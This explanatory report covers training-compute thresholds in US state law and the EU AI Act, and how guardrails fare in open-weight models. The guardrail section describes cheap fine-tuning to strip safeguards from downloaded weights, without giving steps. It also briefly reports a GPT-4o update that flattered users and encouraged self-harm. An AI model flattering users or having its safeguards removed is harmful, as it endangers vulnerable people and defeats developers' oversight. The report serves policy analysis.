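# Compute and model-size thresholds in AI regulation, and whether guardrails hold as models shrink

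## How training compute and model size are measured, and what a guardrail is

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law presumes that an AI model needs oversight. Developers of models above the threshold typically have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and American rules have used 10^26. Legislators began using this measure in 2023 and 2024, when the most capable models were generally those trained with the most computation.

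Two changes have since made that arrangement less reliable. Developers have learned to build equally capable models with less training, so a capable model can now fall below a threshold meant to cover it. Many companies also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Some of these open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal computer, where guardrails, the measures that keep a commercial chatbot from giving harmful help, may not be in place. How serious either problem is depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse, especially a model's size and its training compute.

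### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. The model's size is its number of parameters, usually billions. Training begins with pre-training, in which a computer runs text through the model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer compares the model's prediction of each next token with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This stage usually takes most of the computation. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse dangerous ones.

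Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to how fast it goes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A thousand of these chips would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice because real training runs do not keep chips at full speed.

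Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a standard language model a good estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters active for each token, and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the six comes from. To run one token forward through the model, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back from the error to a correction for every parameter takes about twice as many, so four more.

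Llama 3.1 405B is the plainest case. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The formula omits some operations, mainly those that relate the tokens of a text to one another, which grow with the length of the text. When Erben and colleagues included these, they got 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 6% more.

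DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, is bigger, at 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its parameters sit in many separate blocks, and for each token a routing step picks a few blocks and leaves the others idle. DeepSeek (2024) puts the active parameters at 37 billion and the training text at 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

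That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama. The result depends heavily on the choice of N. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is far above the European threshold, while the model's actual figure is about a third of that threshold.

The arithmetic can be checked against chip records, because training compute also equals the number of chips times the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800. Over those hours, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP requires about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which is plausible because it is roughly a third of what the closely related H100 can do at the usual 16-bit precision. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%.

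The third example is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly the recipe for the smallest Llama 3.1:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

With that much training compute, a model with more parameters trained on less text would have been more capable. Meta deliberately trained its small models on well beyond the compute-optimal amount of text because this makes them perform better for what they cost to run.

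### Why legislators count operations and not parameters

DeepSeek-V3 has about 1.7 times the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, gives estimates for two open models with a starker mismatch. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters (13 billion active) and took an estimated 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but took an estimated 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Mismatches also occur between models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design. According to figures collected in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla took slightly more compute than the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, yet a legal threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered only Gopher.

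A parameter count is also fairly easy to manipulate. Heim and Koessler point out that a mixture-of-experts design can change the count a lot without adding ability, and that a developer can prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily reducing its ability. Training compute reflects both model size and the amount of training text, and a developer who cuts it without changing methods gets a worse model. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model. It also rises with cost, which leaves universities and small firms below the threshold. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark estimated the chip cost at about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26, assuming rents of $2 per chip-hour and adding 50% for failed runs.

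Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability when training methods change. DeepSeek released V3 five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek reported 75.9% for V3, and Meta had reported 73.3% for Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reported scores were 59.1% and 51.1%. The companies may have tested under different conditions, so the gaps deserve little weight, but V3 at least kept pace with Llama while using an eleventh of the training compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that compute is an imperfect guide to risk. It predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts the model's abilities, which predict its risks, but each of these predictions is imprecise. They therefore recommend a compute threshold only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model's actual abilities. A year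 later, Erben and colleagues judged that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, but they still found no better measure available to regulators before a model's release.

### What size decides: where a model can run

Parameter count keeps its importance for a different reason. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in memory, and the space they need is simple to work out:

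memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

All the parameters count toward the memory a model needs, including the idle blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, since any of them may be needed for the next token. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes (GB). Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model takes 4 GB.

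For comparison, many ordinary laptops have 16 GB of memory, a high-end gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 GB, and a data-centre server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB. The table applies the formula to the three worked examples and to OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
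| 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 42 GB | 10 GB | 16 GB laptop or gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 234 GB | 58 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | Server with several such chips |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | Server with several such chips |

Measured memory use is close to this. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) reports that the smaller OpenAI model takes up 41.8 GB at 16 bits before processing any text, and peaks at about 43.5 GB when processing 2,048 tokens. The file OpenAI distributes is 12.8 gibibytes (nearly 14 GB), which is larger than the 4-bit column suggests, because the format uses 4.25 bits per parameter and OpenAI applied it only to the expert blocks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) nonetheless lists 16 GB of memory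 as enough to run the model.

Running a model also takes memory beyond what the weights occupy, and longer texts take more. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a question-answering system for public services whose builders ran their larger models at 4 bits in about 48 GB of consumer graphics memory, which two gaming cards can supply. They capped the text at 10,000 tokens to stay within that memory.

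Quantizing a trained model doesn't change how much compute was used to train it, so a compute threshold applies in the same way whether the model needs a server room or runs on a laptop. DeepSeek-V3 took little compute to train for its size but is still far too big for a home computer. Qwen3-8B took about half as much compute and fits on a laptop.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and inference compute

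Three techniques change what a model can or will do while adding little or nothing to its training compute.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data to change its behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that it typically takes under 1% of the compute used in the original training, and a narrow change can take far less. By the formula above, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute that produced the model. A single A100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about an hour.

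Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Part of the small model's ability therefore comes from the computation used to train the large one, but the European Commission's guidelines do not require that computation to be counted towards the small model's total. The computation used to generate the outputs does count, unless the outputs are public. DeepSeek used distillation to pass on reasoning skills from its R1 series to V3, during a post-training stage that took 5,000 of the project's 2.788 million chip-hours.

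Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model performs to produce its answers, about two per active parameter for each token. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can end up using more compute for answers than for training. Developers now also train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more inference compute to improve the models' abilities. Users of gpt-oss-20b can choose how long it reasons, which changes neither its weights nor its training compute. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI measured 37% correct at the low reasoning setting and 92% at the high one, without any outside tools.

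### Guardrails in the weights and guardrails in the service

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Where the developer puts it determines what happens to it after someone downloads the model.

Some guardrails are in a model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the guardrails. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or can keep dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss. It filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pre-training data and used post-training to teach refusals.

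Other guardrails are part of the service through which a company offers its model. Filters check what users type and what the model writes back. The company can watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. It can also change or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

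A person who runs downloaded weights on a private machine gets none of the service's guardrails and would have to install substitutes. Meta published a separate filter model, Llama Guard 3, together with Llama 3, and a business that wants a safe product has good reason to use it. Anyone else can leave it out, and Casper and colleagues call such external tools valuable to release but trivial to disable. OpenAI warns in its own document that businesses may have to add safeguards themselves to match the protections of its hosted products. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add its own filters and account bans, so the loss of protection is greatest on private machines.

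The guardrails in the weights remain at first, so a person who downloads gpt-oss and makes a prohibited request will ordinarily get a refusal. But that person also has the weights and can change them by fine-tuning, at roughly the cost worked out above. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make the job burdensome. Gaps in knowledge seem to hold up better than trained behavior. The studies Casper and colleagues review suggest that filtering a whole field of science out of the training data gives more durable protection than filtering out toxic text, though results have varied with how developers did the filtering.

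The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. The worry is about the few who are determined. One capable person can also remove the safeguards once and share the modified model, so that others need no skill to use it.

The developer also cannot easily find out that this has happened. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after a download, developers have no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass on a model, and no way to retract it. They can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help to trace a modified copy to its source, but these are harder to maintain in open weights than in a hosted service. Otherwise they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as misuse of similar models on their own platforms. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million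 downloads a month of gpt-oss-120b, none of which OpenAI could retract.

The cases in the following sections bear on whether training compute still identifies the models that matter, and whether a developer or a government can enforce a guardrail on a model in private hands.

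## The American threshold of 10^26 operations

The American threshold started as a stopgap. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a wide range of instructions on AI and required companies to report their most powerful models to the government. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define which models that meant and keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied the requirement to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but legislators in California, New York and Illinois have since written the same number into state law.

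### The executive order and the export rule

A company developing a model above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, its measures for protecting the weights from theft, and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until federal testing guidance appeared, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order required companies to report this information but not to get permission to train or release a model.

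For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. That much training would have put a biological model well over its threshold, while a general chatbot would have needed about 140 times as much to reach 10^26.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, whatever they used them for. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, with machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. Roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips reach that speed at 16-bit precision. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of it. The government would therefore have known about the machines capable of a reportable training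 run as well as the run itself.

The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model", without mentioning training compute. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. It met the definition even if the developer supplied it with safeguards against those uses. The drafters were therefore judging a model by what it could do without its guardrails, which is the right test for weights that anyone can download. But they also assumed that a dangerous model would be large, so an 8-billion-parameter model fell outside the definition however capable it was.

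President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That report is mainly about Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight rather than licensing.

The Biden administration had also used the threshold in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, since a licence cannot control a file that is already on the internet. In May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

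*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast how many models would exceed the export rule's fixed threshold over time. Its median projection was 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with more models crossing the threshold each year than the year before. On that forecast, the main danger was excessive paperwork for regulators and for developers well behind the leaders. Since the forecast was made in April 2025, however, some of the leading models of 2026 have come in below 10^26, which suggests that the threshold may instead cover too few models.

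### The argument over compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, while the executive order was in force. Much of their argument concerns timing. A regulator that wants a developer to secure its weights during training, or to test a model before release, has to identify that developer before there is a finished model to examine. Training compute is one of the few relevant facts available that early. Outsiders can also check it, and a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate the chip cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic rental price. Clark's estimate is $104 million.

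Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure such as compute should trigger only duties that are cheap and easy to lift, while expensive or lasting duties should depend on better measures. A compute threshold can therefore trigger notification and testing, but the test results should determine the safeguards. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though a large audience is not in itself a harm. Heim and Koessler would leave discrimination, privacy and copyright to rules that apply regardless of compute.

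Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, rejected the approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her central claim, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that using more compute at inference can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that distillation and fine-tuning can also improve a model without crossing a threshold.

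Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker directly. They accepted that she had identified real difficulties, and they themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they argued that she had overlooked the limited role of thresholds in existing rules, which is to start an inquiry without deciding its outcome. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes thresholds as an imprecise way to pre-select models for capability tests, reporting and incident monitoring.

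This reply deals with only one of the two mistakes a filter can make. If the threshold covers a harmless model, testing shows that it is harmless, and the developer has lost some time and money. But a dangerous model that falls below the threshold doesn't get tested, because the threshold is what triggers testing. Heim and Koessler offer less on this second mistake. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, count on other regulation to deal with some of the risk from low-compute models, and recommend updating the threshold, but they don't commit to raising or lowering it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, which bring smaller companies over the threshold, and any evidence that the models already covered are safe. The case for a first filter therefore depends on someone updating the threshold in time, and the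 state laws differ from the executive order and from each other in who can do that.

### SB 1047 and the smaller-models veto

California's legislature used the same threshold in Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) defined a "covered model" as one that both used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million in compute at average cloud prices.

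The cost condition would have changed which models the threshold covered. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million and so would not have counted. They also cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so the training run needed to reach $100 million would have kept growing. The bill would also have raised the dollar amount with inflation. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the number of operations, but the $100 million would have stayed in the statute. The bill would not have covered a developer who trained a model from scratch for $50 million, however capable the model was.

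The bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, as the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's duties. By the formula in the previous section, fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on ten million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of that threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes computation on that smaller scale.

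The bill kept the original developer responsible for lesser changes. The developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies, which the bill called "covered model derivatives", did not pose unreasonable risks of mass casualties or comparable harm. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left out the cheap modifications that matter most for guardrails. This was probably a drafting error, because other clauses required the developer to test for the risks of later modification, and the bill's definition of modification included removing safeguards.

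Before training began, a developer also had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, not downloaded ones. After training, the developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. For an open-weight model, the developer had to judge before release how others might modify it, because intervening later would be impossible.

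Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to choosing models by their cost and computation. Covering only the most expensive models, he wrote, could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of where it was used or whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

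The two objections are hard to satisfy together. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law has to cover more developers, including the small ones that a compute threshold exempts. Newsom proposed no measure to replace compute and gave no example of a dangerous small model, but he asked for rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. DeepSeek-V3 provided some of that evidence three months later. It performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B and was trained with about a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold. This supported the view that models trained with less compute can be as capable as those trained with more, but did not yet show that they can be as dangerous. Llama 3.1 405B would also have fallen below the threshold.

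In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sharply criticized Newsom's preference for looking at how people use a system. He argued that if developers build a system unsafely, nobody can enforce restrictions on what users do with it. This claim is too strong for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect, but much more persuasive for a model on a private computer.

### What SB 53 covers

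Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act keeps the compute threshold he had objected to but drops the vetoed bill's cost condition. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same wording as in Biden's order.

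The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and developers use it heavily to teach models to reason. A company that pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model.

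Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons: the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, later training usually added only about 1%, and re-measuring a model each time someone fine-tuned it would be a burden. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, and later training had already added about 14% to the compute of one large model, the most they knew of. California's rule counts later training too, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by moving work from one stage of training to another. This advantage matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the total.

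The burden they feared also looks limited, because the statute defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Neither a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model nor a person who downloads an open-weight frontier model and removes its guardrails seems to qualify. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is more cautious. It compares SB 53's definition with New York's nearly identical one and advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

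SB 53 then divides frontier developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a September 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly, late amendments required the main safety document only from large developers and a lighter report from the others.

The lighter duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and mostly concern individual models. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a short report giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must not make materially false statements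 about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

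Large frontier developers must also publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. They must send summaries of those internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. When they release a frontier model, their report must also summarize the risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

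The revenue test only limits which frontier developers have the heavier duties. A company that earns $50 billion a year but keeps every model at 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue has only the lighter duties, even if its model is the most powerful in the world. A large frontier developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with their other models.

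SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its own safeguards and then follow them, but it does not prescribe any particular guardrail. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification and copying, so an open-weight release requires the same report as a hosted one. The rule on securing weights applies only before release. After that, the developer's only duty towards downloaded copies is essentially to report any critical incident it discovers.

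SB 53 does less than Biden's order did to cover the "smaller, specialized models" that Newsom mentioned in his veto message. It has no separate threshold for biological models, and it covers only foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model trained only on DNA and protein sequences would probably fall outside the law at any amount of compute, whereas the executive order would have covered it at 10^23 operations. The legislature did acknowledge in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

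### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those at a compute cost above $5 million. The distillation clause was an attempt to track capability as it passes from a large model to a smaller one, which a count of operations alone cannot do.

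The clause was narrower than it sounds. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 come to about $5.6 million, so a distilled model would have needed a training run almost as large as V3's to meet the definition. The 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section would have cost roughly $700,000, too little to qualify. The act's duties also fell only on "large developers", who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company that distilled someone else's frontier model would have had no duties even if its own model met the definition. The clause would mainly have stopped the largest developers from treating their own bigger distilled models as exempt.

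Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in an accompanying memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the whole article. The new text from the New York State Senate uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer almost word for word, and no longer mentions distillation. On a plain reading, a model trained on a stronger model's outputs is now measured only by its own training compute, excluding the compute used to train the stronger model.

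The amendment also removed the original ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Cooley also lists a yearly outside audit among the deleted provisions, but the bill the legislature passed in 2025 contains no audit requirement.

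New York is still stricter than California in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, which includes their major owners, before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They also pay for the office that supervises them, which is part of the Department of Financial Services and can write further rules.

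Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same 10^26 threshold, the same rule for counting later training and the same $500 million revenue test. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements, including its own framework, but not whether its models are safe. The audit does not cover models below the threshold.

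The table sets the current definitions beside the two versions that did not last.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE as first signed (2025) | SB 53, amended RAISE and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26, including later training |
| Minimum compute cost | $100 million | $100 million | None |
| Fine-tuning another developer's model | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
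| Distilled models | No separate rule | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Company test | None | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the fuller duties |
| Ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois law's framework and audit duties begin a year later. Congress could still override all three, and Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging it to do so.

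Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws differ. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models operate in all three states. Deadlines, fees and audits vary, but the threshold is better described as a national standard, so a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations falls outside all three laws.

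Changing the number will be slow. Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce redefine the covered models, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, once a year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition applied to them, and whether outsiders could verify it. Heim and Koessler favoured compute partly for these two qualities, so the review is more likely to lead to a different number than to a different measure. Agencies in New York and Illinois will include any recommended updates in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

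## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's threshold is a tenth of the American one and is part of a much broader law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers many kinds of AI product. One chapter sets two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. All providers, meaning those who develop a general-purpose model and put it on the EU market under their own name, have to disclose certain information about it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them for dangers and reduce any they find.

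A model's tier depends largely on its training compute, with thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also move individual models below 10^25 into the upper tier, whereas the American state laws define a frontier model by compute alone.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act requires "significant generality" for the lower tier but gives no compute figure. An explanatory recital adds that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. At Clark's prices, a training run of that size costs about $100,000, so the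 lower tier includes small companies.

To arrive at 10^23 operations, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters each, which it did not name. The estimates run from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The lowest is for the model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest model has 600 million parameters but exceeds 10^23, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Its weights take up 1.2 GB at 16 bits, which is small enough for a phone.

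The Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it to 10^23 because the draft's reference models below that level were research projects by academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

The figure is only indicative. A model limited to transcribing speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, while an exceptionally versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23.

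Providers in the lower tier must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a provider to test a model for dangerous abilities or give it guardrails. The 8-billion-parameter model from the first section, at 7.2 × 10^23 operations, would be in this tier, as would Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.

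### The presumption of systemic risk

The upper tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined in the Act as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can specify benchmarks for assessing these capabilities. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, which performed comparably, was trained with a third of the threshold.

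Providers in this tier must evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks. The duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main pre-training run. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

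A provider has to estimate a model's total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the Commission can know about a model months before anyone can test it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total, since later training also counts toward it.

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If it merges the weights of several models, it adds up the computation used to train each one. It can leave out computation for safety tests, exploratory research that only informed its staff, and the training of auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

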